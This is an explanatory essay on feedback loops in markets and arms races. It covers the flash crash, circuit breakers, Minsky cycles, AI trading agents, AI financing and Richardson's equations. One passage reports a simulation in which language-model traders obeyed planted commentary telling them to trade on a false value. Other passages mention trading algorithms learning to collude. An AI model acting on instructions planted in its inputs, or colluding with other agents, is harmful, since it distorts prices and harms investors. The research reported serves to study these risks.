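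Many individual shares and funds fell further than the E-mini and kept falling after it had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades came from small investors, whose stop orders had triggered sales when there were hardly any buyers.

High-frequency traders, who use fast computers to buy and sell all day while holding little at any time, got much of the blame. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts from their behaviour over the three days before the crash. These accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts net, so they could not have absorbed the selling by long-term investors, who in the minutes before the low were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy. The statistical relation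 between the fast traders' trading and the price did not change significantly during the fall, which counts against the claim that they panicked or switched strategy. The slower market makers did change their behaviour.

Still, an unchanged strategy can do more harm in a thin market than in a deep one. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further as they sold. On ordinary days, too, they tended to trade just before the price changed. They made about 34 per cent of the trades that accepted an existing offer to sell, but 58 per cent of the last such trades before the price rose. A 2014 draft of the paper concluded that they had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. The published version makes no causal claims about the link between the traders'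 holdings and the price, because each affects the other.

The large seller's role is also disputed. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the seller's program had only posted offers and waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen, cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, later found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

The flash crash was only a brief disturbance because its feedback, buyers retreating as the price fell, did not hold the price at the bottom. The trade publication FOW reported in *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* that investigators had found a firm that did nothing but sell between 2:32 and 2:51. If that firm was the mutual fund group, as the times suggest, the price rose for six minutes while the original seller was still selling. The whole episode, from the start of the program to the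 near-complete recovery, took 36 minutes.

Markets may remain prone to such episodes. The US government bond market had a similar one on 15 October 2014, and Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that flash events may now be a normal feature of automated markets. Part of the reason is that standing ready to buy at every moment costs money, so the firms that do it keep only enough capacity for ordinary days.

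### Trading halts and the rush to sell before them

A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too far. Under rules that US regulators approved in 2012, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops all share trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens near the end of the day. The halt gives buyers time to arrive and lenders time to find out whether anything has happened to the companies. In the forced-sale example, it pauses the selling between one round and the next.

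A circuit breaker can also set off a selling loop. An investor who fears being unable to sell during a halt will want to sell before it. His sale pushes the price closer to the trigger, which gives the next investor a stronger reason to hurry. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares model markets with and without a circuit breaker. In the market with one, the price became far more volatile as it neared the trigger, large drops became more likely, and trading surged. The paper reports that market data support these predictions.

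In their draft abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted in *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), the effect of a trading halt on welfare depends on why people trade. A halt does harm if it keeps them from sharing risks and does good if it stops irrational speculation. US exchanges halted share trading on four days in March 2020 as the coronavirus pandemic spread. In an article by MIT Sloan, the business school, Chen questioned whether the market needed such frequent pauses during a major fundamental shock. A pause can give absent buyers time to return, but it does not change the bad news behind a fall in prices.

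China's experience was worse. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a 5 per cent move in its main index and a halt for the rest of the day after 7 per cent. When trading resumed after the first halt, a further move of only two percentage points would close the market for the day. The market closed early on 4 January and again on 7 January, and the authorities then suspended the scheme. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to steady prices, delayed price adjustment to news and added to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) finds that, on one measure, the pull of individual shares towards their own daily price ceilings grew sixfold as the index came within 3 per cent of the market-wide trigger. The sample contained few shares, so the size of that effect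 is uncertain.

The design of the trigger probably explains some of the difference from the five-second pause of 2010. Everyone can see how far an index is from a fixed percentage loss, but it is much harder to see how close a chain of hidden stop orders is to moving the price by 6 points. Traders also have little reason to rush to sell before a halt that lasts only five seconds. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* supports the general idea with a model in which a halt that depends on volatility, not on the price level, weakens the magnet effect.

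In Diamond and Dybvig's simple case, a bank that suspends withdrawals removes the reason to run, because depositors who wait are assured of more than they would get by running. Suspending trading on an exchange gives investors no assurance about the price when it reopens, so it only limits how long they can sell.

### Crash, depression or cycle

A fall in prices moves a market from one state to another, and the new state may or may not be an attractor. After the flash crash, the market returned to where it had started. The credit freeze of 2008, when banks and other lenders became unwilling to lend even to one another, is a better candidate for a dangerous attractor.

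In such a freeze, the availability of funding settles at a low level. High margins keep traders away, thin trading keeps margins high, and lenders hold back because they expect others to. The boundary between this state and normal trading depends on how much capital banks and traders have left. The US recession that began in December 2007 lasted until June 2009, and unemployment, which was 5 per cent at the start, did not return to that level until the autumn of 2015. Harm accumulated throughout, as firms without credit cut production and jobs.

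These dates show persistence, but not that the economy had moved to a second attractor. Households that are slowly paying off debts will spend less for years even if the economy has only one resting state and is returning to it. Also, nobody observed how long the freeze would have lasted by itself, because central banks lent on an enormous scale and governments put capital into banks. Credit markets recovered after this help. They may have needed it to push them across a boundary, or they may have been recovering already and the help sped this up.

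In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, an illiquid market offers large profits per dollar to anyone who still has capital. Those profits should attract new money and end the freeze, a balancing feedback that makes the illiquid state unlikely to be permanent. In practice the money may arrive slowly, because investors who have just lost money tend to withdraw what remains. The freeze can still be dangerous if new capital takes a year to arrive and firms run out of cash within weeks.

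The evidence for the mechanism is strong enough to guide policy even if the second attractor is unproven. *When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (2009), a study of how crowded trades unwind, argues that monetary policy can affect asset prices and the supply of credit through its effect on margins and funding. A central bank acts directly on the selling loop when it lends against assets that nobody will currently buy. If there are two equilibria, this lending can be temporary, like the subsidy in the stag hunt, provided it lasts until traders have rebuilt their capital.

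The economist Hyman Minsky traced the danger to the good years before a crash. *Minsky financial instability, interscale feedback, percolation and Marshall-Walras disequilibrium* (Solomon and Golo, 2018) describes how he classified firms by their ability to pay their debts. A hedge firm earns enough to cover both interest and repayments. A speculative firm can cover only the interest and has to borrow again when a loan falls due, and a Ponzi firm cannot cover even the interest. A firm that owes 100 at 5 per cent interest and earns 8 a year can pay the 5 in interest but not much of the debt, so it is speculative. If the rate rises to 9 per cent, it becomes a Ponzi firm even though its debt and earnings have not changed.

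During a long calm period, few borrowers fail, lenders grow confident, and more firms take on debt they can carry only while conditions stay good. This is why Minsky argued that stability is destabilising. Eventually some firms default and lenders raise their rates, which pushes other firms from speculative to Ponzi finance and causes further defaults. Solomon and Golo represent this as an unstable fixed point where the supply of loans meets the demand for them. A small departure in either direction grows, first as a boom in lending and later as a wave of failures.

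An unstable fixed point alone produces only a runaway boom or bust. For the cycle to repeat, something must also turn the boom into a bust and the bust into a recovery. Defaults can end a boom, and a recovery could begin as bankruptcies clear old debts and lenders forget the last crisis. If both turns happen reliably, the whole cycle is the attractor. In Solomon and Golo's model, however, links between firms can produce several fixed points, so an economy might also get stuck partway through the cycle.

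A cycle of this kind is hard to confirm from history because crises are rare and irregularly spaced, and repeated random shocks can also produce irregular booms and busts in an economy with a single stable resting state. If the shocks stopped, the swings would die out in the stable economy, while in Minsky's economy the calm itself would lead to the next crisis.

Changes in the rules can also alter the pattern. US banks suffered repeated runs before the 1930s, but Diamond and Dybvig wrote in 1983 that the institutions set up since the Depression had prevented runs for half a century. Even if boom and bust form an attractor, it exists only under particular rules about who may borrow, how much, and who guarantees the debt.

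## What AI traders and the AI investment boom change

Bank runs, forced sales and a lack of buyers caused crashes long before AI traders existed. Some people expect AI to make crashes more likely because investors will hand their decisions to agents that are built on a few models and given the same information, so the agents will buy and sell together. They also expect the agents to act faster than people can intervene. According to this argument, once the agents manage enough money, their joint selling will push prices down, which will prompt them to sell more.

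The new element in this argument is shared-model risk, the risk that many AI agents make the same mistakes at the same time because they use the same or similar models or information. Fast trading programs already existed in 2010, and any large group of sellers moves prices. But acting together is not harmful in itself. If a million agents correctly identify a share as underpriced, their buying corrects the price sooner than if half of them had disagreed.

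### How much error survives in a crowd

Suppose N agents each estimate what a share is worth. Each agent's error has variance s², a measure of its typical squared size. Any two agents' errors have correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move in step. The price responds to all the agents at once, so what matters is the variance of their average error. Adding up N errors gives N variances of s² and N(N − 1) cross terms of r·s², and averaging divides the total by N²:

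variance of average error = [N·s² + N(N − 1)·r·s²] / N² = (1 − r)·s²/N + r·s²

Adding agents shrinks only the part of the variance that is divided by N. A hundred agents have 1 per cent of the variance of one agent when r is zero, but 50.5 per cent when r is 0.5. In the second case, adding more agents can't bring the variance below 50 per cent.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) calls r·s² the risk floor and measures it for language models. Seven models each decided how much to buy or sell in 64 market scenarios, which differed in the gap between price and fair value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. The researchers averaged each model's five answers to each scenario and fitted a line relating that model's trades to the gap. They treated the part of the trades that the line did not explain as the model's error, then compared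 these errors across all 21 pairs of models.

A single model's error had a variance of 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48 between the models' errors. The average error of ten such models would have a variance of about 0.011, compared with 0.002 for ten independent models. Even with many more models, the variance would stay about as high as that of two independent models averaged together.

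Pairs of models that scored higher on general tests of ability had more strongly correlated errors. Ability and whether the pair came from the same company together explained 48 per cent of the variation in error correlation using one ability score, and 58 per cent using another. Coming from the same company made no significant difference, so Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more companies would not address the main cause. They suggest, without having tested either explanation, that better models may pick out the same features from overlapping training data, or that training models to give the answers people prefer makes them alike.

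The sample is small for such conclusions. The models came from four companies, with at most two from each, so only three of the 21 pairs shared a maker. Each model also appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence. Some of what counts as error here is a sensible shared reaction, such as buying less when analysts are gloomy. Averaging five answers also removes much of the randomness that would make two traders using the same model act differently, so the correlation between single decisions is probably below 0.48. Other work does support the basic finding that models make similar errors. Ross and colleagues cite Kim and co-authors (2025), who compared more than 350 language models and found roughly 60 per cent agreement on incorrect answers.

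### When everyone reads the same false report

Ross and colleagues then built a simulated market to test how correlated agents affect prices. Each simulation ran for 100 rounds and had one asset, whose true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and dropped to 90 after two thirds. Language models traded alongside "noise traders", which bought and sold at random, and the price moved in proportion to net orders. In each simulation all the language-model traders were copies of one model, and the researchers varied their share of the market.

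The average gap between price and true value shrank steadily as AI traders replaced noise traders, whichever of the three models was tested. With no noise traders left, the gap was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, left the largest gap because it traded most cautiously against a wrong price.

The result reversed when the agents shared misleading information. In every round, each agent received eight comments claiming that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and telling it to trade on a lower figure. With only AI traders in the market, the pricing error reached five to seven times its level with only noise traders. Every order the agents placed under neutral commentary had moved the price towards the true value, but under the misleading commentary only 68 per cent of Gemini's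 orders, 54 per cent of Haiku's and 42 per cent of Sonnet's did so.

Because the comments contained an instruction, the experiment partly measures how readily a model follows instructions planted in its news feed. That is a realistic form of attack, but ordinary bad news is seldom so unanimous and does not come with instructions. The researchers ran each condition only three times in this experiment and five times in the earlier one. The market had a single asset whose true value did not depend on trading, and no trader had lenders who could force a sale. Ross and colleagues say they also left out strategic adaptation, which occurs in real markets. For example, other investors might notice that the AI traders had been fooled and buy from them at the low price.

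The experiment shows a market settling at a wrong price. Suppose the commentary convinces every agent that a share worth 100 is worth only 75. They sell above 75 and buy below it, so the price returns to 75 after any small change. While the commentary continues, 75 is an attractor, maintained by the same balancing feedback that keeps the price near 100 when agents are well informed. But the agents corrected wrong prices under neutral commentary, so they should correct this one when the misleading comments stop.

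For the error to last longer, the price would have to affect the information the agents receive or their finances. Commentators might take the low price as proof that the gloomy story was right, or the fall might use up the capital of the investors who correctly doubted it. In the simulation, the agents got the same commentary whatever the price did.

### Algorithms that learn to run

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, European Central Bank, 2026) did find AI agents that trapped themselves. It simulated a mutual fund whose investors could either redeem their shares or stay. When economic fundamentals were weak enough, the fund failed whatever the investors did, and when they were strong enough, it could survive even if everyone redeemed. In between, there were two equilibria, as in a bank run.

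Investors that used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method, all redeemed even when fundamentals were strong. The hot stove effect explains this. The organisation scholars Jerker Denrell and James March named it after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either.

Suppose that staying pays 2 in four cases out of five and nothing in the fifth, an average of 1.6, while redeeming always pays 1. The algorithm starts with correct estimates of both. After each attempt, it moves its estimate for the chosen action halfway towards the payoff. A single default cuts the estimate for staying from 1.6 to 0.8. This is below the estimate of 1 for redeeming, so the algorithm redeems every time and gets no more information about staying. If the algorithm instead overrates staying, it keeps choosing it, and the payoffs correct the estimate.

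Of the results on AI traders, this one comes closest to a harmful attractor. The share of investors redeeming settles at 100 per cent and stays there because the algorithms get no new evidence. In the middle range of fundamentals, an investor who stays while the others redeem also loses money, which further discourages experimenting. How long the state lasts depends on how often the algorithms try staying anyway. A trading firm could probably avoid it by training its algorithms on many simulated defaults and forcing them to keep testing both options. Better information did little to help the simple learners in this study, which still redeemed when they were given private estimates of the fundamentals.

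Trading algorithms can also learn to collude in ways that benefit them all (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025). Anand and colleagues contrast this with their own result, in which the fund investors all lose by rushing to redeem.

Language models behaved differently in the fund experiment. They did not learn from repeated losses. Their redemptions fell as fundamentals improved, and none of them redeemed when fundamentals were strong. In the middle range, where economic theory permits either outcome, identical copies with identical instructions made different choices. The researchers used another language model to sort the investors' written reasoning and found that the copies disagreed about what the others would do. The instructions gave them no reason to expect one outcome over the other. This disagreement mostly vanished when fundamentals were very weak or very strong. A model's written reasoning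 does not always faithfully record how it reached its answer, but the choices fit this account.

These copies of one model disagreed, while the different models that Ross and colleagues tested tended to agree. This is probably because Ross and colleagues gave their agents a fair value to aim at, while the fund investors had to guess one another's intentions. So two investors that use the same model won't necessarily act together.

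Anand and colleagues found that giving each copy its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fundamentals remedied the unpredictability. The copies' expectations converged and they took the same action, which prevents a run only if that action is to stay invested.

### Shared opinions and shared selling rules

Investors can sell in unison without AI. Before the crash of October 1987, institutions managed $60 billion to $90 billion of shares under portfolio insurance, which used formulas that told them to sell as prices fell. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) asks whether AI wealth advisers would recreate this collective selling on a larger scale, with the same few models and risk rules guiding millions of accounts.

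Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated clients whose agents trade 20 large US shares, using real daily returns from 1990 to 2022. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. Kohli set the correlation between their opinions about shares to the level that Ross and colleagues estimated, so the study is not separate evidence that models agree. In the worst 1 per cent of five-day periods, the agents' own trading lowered the share index by at least 1.4 per cent when they managed 5 per cent of the market, and by at least 2.2 per cent when they managed 15 per cent.

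Relying on fewer AI companies for models did not make these falls worse. An agent that prefers one company's shares usually sells another's to buy them. If a million agents share the preference, one price rises and the other drops, but the index hardly moves. The index falls when agents move from shares into cash, which in the simulation they do mainly because of automatic risk rules. Half the clients have a volatility target, which reduces their holdings when prices swing more widely. Three in ten have a drawdown control, which halves their holdings after a 15 per cent loss. These rules respond to the same market, whichever company supplied the model.

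The remedies that worked were therefore the ones that changed the rules and the timing of trades.

| Measure | Change in the agents' worst index falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers instead of one dominant one | None measurable |
| Adding strong random variation to each agent's opinions | +12% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Varying the settings of the risk rules between clients | −52% |
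| Capping the agents' trading on days of heavy selling | −27% to −59% |
| Spreading, varied settings and a moderate cap together | −63% |

Random variation in opinions backfired because it made the agents trade far more. The tightest cap gave the largest reduction of any single measure, but it restricted trading on more than half of all days. In the combined package, the cap was needed on fewer than one day in a hundred, and clients had no measurable loss. The best remedy depended on the type of rule. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the settings cut the worst falls by 65 per cent. Slower trading did much less, because it does not change the volatility that everyone sees. When every agent had a drawdown control, spreading the sales over five days worked better.

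Kohli concludes that the concentration of models produces shared opinions, which lead to crowding, in which many clients buy or sell the same shares together. Stronger opinions raised the extreme five-day moves in single shares from 3.9 to 4.85 per cent without enlarging the falls in the index. The evidence about concentration is weaker, since replacing a dominant provider with ten equal ones changed those extreme moves by 3 per cent or less, within the margin of error. The change was small because models from different providers still agreed on a great deal. Tailoring opinions to each client had a larger effect, reducing the extreme moves of single shares relative to the index by 15 per cent among agents with strong opinions.

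Concentration made a fault in one provider's model more damaging. A false pessimistic signal to a provider with 80 per cent of the agents pushed the index down by about 1 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent when the signal went to one of ten equal providers. Having several providers protects a market against a fault at one of them, but it does not help if all the models act on the same false report.

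Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10 per cent of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 fall of about 40 per cent by nearly 9 percentage points. They did not deepen the 2008 low, because they sold early in that slower decline and bought back before it ended.

The feedback loop was weak. Kohli derives a formula like the one for forced sales, in which the cascade never ends once the feedback strength reaches 1. The estimated strength reached only 0.06, which enlarges a fall by about 6 per cent, even when every agent followed a selling rule and the price responded in full proportion to sales. Under the more realistic assumption that each further sale moves the price less than the one before, Kohli found no tipping point within the range tested.

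The simulation behind that result assumes that buyers absorb 5 per cent of the outstanding selling pressure every day. Prices in it therefore always recover, so it could not have shown a market that gets stuck. It represents other investors only through this steady buying, but real investors might buy early and soften the fall, or sell ahead of the agents and deepen it. Kohli's results are more useful for deciding which safeguards to try than for estimating how likely a crash is.

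### What AI agents do in markets today

There is almost no data on trading by such agents, as Kohli acknowledges. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic trading based on machine learning makes up 60 to 70 per cent of share trading in the United States and other major markets. Much of that is done by specialised programs that forecast prices or place orders, not agents that read the news and decide what to own. The Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026), said in *Agents of change* in June 2026 that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

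Private investors have adopted AI advice faster. In a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors cited by Kohli, 62 per cent used AI tools for investment decisions and 22 per cent used them to help with portfolio decisions. Asking a chatbot about a share before deciding whether to buy it is still very different from having an agent trade unprompted. Most public evidence about trading agents comes from research prototypes. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 185 studies and found 80 that had tested a complete trading system, of which only 47 reported how they accounted for trading costs.

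AI agents act faster than people can intervene, but this matters less than it sounds. An agent that needs seconds to read and answer is slower than the high-frequency traders of 2010, and an automatic pause interrupted that year's flash crash. Speed makes more difference where customers used to be the slow party. In Kohli's simulation, agents that checked every account daily and traded at once caused falls about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those from an adviser with the same opinions that reviewed each client monthly. According to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November 2026 that agents acting for ordinary depositors could accelerate bank runs and overwhelm traditional safeguards. The agents could do this without making any mistake, just by moving the money as soon as a run looked likely.

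Central bankers have grown more concerned. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The two statements are compatible, since the first described current use and the second described what agents might do. The committee's November 2026 assessment also considered what happens when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

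After a parliamentary committee accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach, Breeden replied in a letter that it was running experiments to test for herding that could amplify a sell-off (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). In her June speech, she said the Bank was working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to learn which features of an agent's design cause herding. She also raised the possibility of a "kill switch" that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Like any trading halt that traders can see coming, it could produce a magnet effect.

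Trading was not her most pressing worry about AI. She gave that place to cyber attacks, which could disrupt many financial firms at once.

### Could the AI boom itself end in a crash?

AI could also cause a crash in a more old-fashioned way, without any AI traders, if investors have paid too much for shares in AI companies. Share prices reflect expected profits, and the companies building AI have to earn enough to cover the cost of their data centres. In November 2026, the Bank of England judged that share valuations still looked "stretched" on some measures, even after recent sharp falls, and depended heavily on technology companies delivering the profits expected from AI (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*).

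The timing of those profits matters as much as their size. Suppose a data centre costs 100, its equipment lasts five years and investors require a return of 8 per cent a year. It then has to earn about 25 a year. If customers arrive two years late, it earns 25 in only three of the five years. The investment is then worth only about 55 at the outset, even though yearly earnings match the forecast once customers arrive. LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause 'bubble' to burst* reports a speech in which Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, said there are good reasons to think the world moves faster now, but that the timing may still not live up to market expectations.

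Who bears such a loss depends on who financed the construction. Breeden recalled that in April 2026 the Bank's policy committee found that large technology companies had so far financed most AI infrastructure from their own cash flow and equity. Their shareholders can lose a great deal without anyone having to sell. But borrowing was growing rapidly, some of it in new and complex forms. By November, the companies building the largest AI data centres were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt that year. Milliken and Seers also reported for Reuters that the wider sector's borrowing exceeded the annual borrowing of most governments, including Britain's.

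A data-centre company whose customers arrive later than expected may have to refinance its loans when they fall due, as Minsky's speculative firms do. Rising interest rates make this harder, and in October 2026 the Bank raised its rate for the first time in more than three years. Investors in AI companies may have borrowed too. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that leverage in equity markets had increased significantly in the months before July. A fall in AI shares could therefore force indebted investors to sell those shares and other assets.

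The Bank also described the financing of the expansion as increasingly "circular". In a typical circular deal, a chip maker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker's sales rise by $10 billion, although no outside customer has paid anything. If investors value the chip maker at five times its sales, its market value rises by $50 billion, which makes the next such investment easier. This reinforcing feedback can also run in reverse, with lower share prices leading to fewer investments and fewer orders. Such deals can still be sound. A supplier may have good reason to finance a growing customer, and the investment can pay off if the developer's own customers eventually pay enough. Until they do, outsiders find it hard to distinguish real demand from sales that the chip maker has financed itself.

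The argument that earnings will justify the spending is that AI is improving quickly and many businesses could use it. Breeden said that the length of software task the latest models can complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024, and that progress might have sped up since. Bailey called himself an optimist and said that AI could raise the sustainable growth rate of many economies. Companies that can pay for much of the building from existing profits can also wait longer for customers than a start-up that relies on loans.

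The weakest part of this case is the assumption that a useful technology will be a profitable investment. If several companies offer similar models, competition may pass most of the benefit to customers through low prices. AI could then raise productivity across the economy while the owners of the data centres lose money. Bailey's optimism about growth is therefore consistent with his warning about a bubble. However, today's high valuations could also prove too low if profits grow as fast as the most confident investors expect.

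A boom of this kind is a runaway while it lasts, because the feedback between share prices, investment and orders has no level at which it settles. A crash could lead to a brief disturbance or a lasting slump. The data centres would still exist, and cheap computing would attract new users, which is a balancing feedback. But the equipment soon becomes obsolete, which limits how long the owners can wait for demand to recover. A slump would last only if the damage spread to lenders and they refused credit even to sound companies, as they did in 2008.

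In the autumn of 2026, worries about AI and technology companies pushed major share indices down by around 4 to 6 per cent over three months. The Bank reported limited effects on other markets, and the losses evidently did not start a self-reinforcing sell-off. But as with the depositors in Diamond's example, the fading of one shock is little evidence that a somewhat larger one would also fade. The Bank thought that the spread and growing complexity of AI financing made it increasingly likely that stress in one area would reach others.

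## Arms races as a pair of equations

Arms races are slower than market crashes because they run through government budgets over years, but a reinforcing feedback may drive them too. One country arms because it feels threatened, its neighbour then feels threatened and arms as well, and both end up poorer and no safer. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He traced it to anarchy, the lack of a higher authority to protect groups from one another. Each group seeks power to protect itself, which makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst. Herz called this a "vicious circle", and it can start even if no group wants to conquer another.

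Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about extending a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Russia built a line there and Britain did not, Britain would be much worse off. If both built one, they would have spent a lot of money for no advantage, but Britain would be no less safe. The army therefore favoured building, and did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

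The dilemma is milder when governments can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and when defence is cheaper than attack. Suppose one country spends 100 on forces that could attack its neighbour, and the neighbour can restore its safety by spending 50 on defence. If the first country then needs 25 to offset that 50, and each later response is also half the size of the last, the additions shrink towards zero and the two countries spend 200 in all. If it takes 120 to offset 100, each response is larger than the last and the spending never stops. Jervis concluded that countries with reasonable security needs can probably avoid an arms race when defence has the advantage.

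### Richardson's two equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who made major contributions to the mathematics of weather, had described this process decades earlier. He began working on the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, traces how his equations came to shape later research. The prisoner's dilemma gives each side only the choice of arming or not arming, whereas Richardson's model tracks how much each side has and how fast that amount changes:

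dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is the level of arms in country X and y the level in country Y. The term ky is X's reaction to its rival. The more arms Y has, the faster X builds, and k measures how strongly X reacts. Richardson called the term −ax fatigue. Arms cost money, so a large arsenal slows further building. The constant g stands for grievance, which pushes X to arm however many arms Y has. It can be negative if goodwill between the countries outweighs their complaints. In the second equation, l, b and h are the corresponding constants for Y.

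To find the resting levels, set both rates of change to zero. The solution is

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

Whether the countries settle there depends on the product of the two reactions. Suppose X adds one unit of arms and keeps it. Y's own resting level then rises by l/b. This raises X's resting level by k/a for every unit that Y has added, or by kl/(ab) altogether. If that fraction is below 1, each round of reactions is smaller than the last. If it is above 1, each round is larger. The stability condition is therefore

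ab > kl

A more formal derivation gives the same answer. Near the resting point, any displacement is a sum of two parts that change as e^(λt), where the two values of λ solve λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. Both values are real, their sum is −(a + b), which is negative, and their product is ab − kl. If the product is positive, both values are negative and the displacement dies away, but if it is negative, one value is positive and the displacement grows.

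A pair can be stable even if one country reacts strongly to the other. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) gives an example with k = 3, a = 2, l = 0.25 and b = 1. Country X eventually adds 1.5 units for each extra unit in Y, but Y adds only 0.25 units for each extra unit in X, so the fraction is 0.375 and the pair is stable.

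The equations are easiest to follow when the two countries are identical. Let a = b = 0.3 per year, g = h = 1 unit per year, and k = l, so that both countries react equally strongly to each other. The resting level for each is then 1/(0.3 − k). A country with no rival would settle at about 3.3 units. The table shows what happens when both countries start with no arms.

| k and l | Resting level | After 10 years | After 40 years |
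|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10 | 6.3 | 9.8 |
| 0.29 | 100 | 9.5 | 33 |
| 0.31 | None | 10.5 | 49 |
| 0.40 | None | 17 | 536 |

Raising the reaction strength from 0.2 to 0.29 makes the resting level ten times as high. It also slows the approach to that level, as usually happens near a threshold, with the characteristic return time rising from 10 years to 100. Two countries just inside the stable range can therefore build up arms for a lifetime and look exactly like two countries in an endless race.

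### Why the unstable case is a runaway

At k = l = 0.4, the formula gives a resting level of −10, which no country can have. From any possible starting point, arms on both sides grow, eventually doubling about every seven years. Nothing in the model stops this growth. Richardson suggested that it could end in war, and Smith adds that in principle it could end in bankruptcy. Both outcomes depend on factors outside the equations, so the unstable case is a runaway rather than an attractor.

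With equal coefficients, the gap between the two arsenals shrinks during the runaway at a rate of a + k, or 0.7 per year, while their total grows. The countries draw level within a few years and then climb together, so an observer who watched only the balance of power would think the situation was stable.

An unstable system can also run downward. Suppose goodwill replaces grievance, so that g = h = −1, with reactions still at 0.4. The resting level is now +10, but any departure from it grows. If both countries start above 10, say at 12, they still arm without limit. If both start below it, say at 8, they disarm until they reach zero, where they stay because arms cannot go below that. Joint disarmament is then an attractor with a boundary at 10.

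The stable case has only one attractor. If both countries in the first row of the table scrapped all their arms, they would return to 10, because neither their fears nor their grievances would have changed. A lasting reduction requires a change in the coefficients, which one country can sometimes achieve without the other's agreement. In the runaway with k = l = 0.4, if Y halves its reaction to 0.2, the product kl falls to 0.08, just below ab, which is 0.09. The race then ends at high but finite levels, with X at 70 and Y at 50.

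### What happens when both sides respond late

Governments do not react at once. Intelligence services need time to count the other side's weapons, parliaments debate, and factories take years to deliver. Faria and Martynyuk examine a version of the model in which each country responds to arms levels as they were some time ago. If τ is the delay, the first equation becomes

dx/dt = k·y(t − τ) − a·x(t − τ) + g

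and the second changes in the same way. They prove that a pair with ab > kl returns to its resting point only if the delay is shorter than

τ = π × [(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4(ab − kl))] / [4(ab − kl)]

For a = b = 0.3 and k = l = 0.2, ab − kl is 0.05 and the square root is 0.4. The critical delay is π × 0.2/0.2, or about 3.14 years. Hill had earlier put the limit three times as high, which would be about 9.4 years here. Faria and Martynyuk correct this.

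The instability resembles that of a shower with a long pipe. A person who finds the water cold turns the tap towards hot, feels no change, and turns it further. By the time the hot water arrives, he has turned the tap much too far, and he then makes the same mistake in the other direction. In the symmetric arms model, the gap between the countries swings in a similar way. Suppose X is ahead. X eases off while Y catches up, but both act on old figures, so X keeps easing off and Y keeps building after they have drawn level, and Y overtakes. At the critical delay, the lead passes back and forth in a cycle of about 12.6 years, four times the delay. The total of the two arsenals would begin to swing only at a delay of nearly 16 years.

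When the two countries are alike, the critical delay simplifies to π/(2(a + k)), so stronger reactions shorten it. At k = 0.29 it is about 2.7 years. Stronger fatigue also shortens it, which is surprising because fatigue limits arms when it acts promptly. Fatigue that acts late adds to the overcorrection.

The result depends on the delay in fatigue. If each country reacted late to its rival but immediately to the burden of its own arms, a pair with ab > kl would stay stable however long the delay. A finance ministry usually knows about its own country's deficit before an intelligence service knows about foreign missiles, so the true limit on the delay, if there is one, is probably longer than the formula gives. Faria and Martynyuk also note that a single fixed delay is a simplification, since governments draw on a long period of observation.

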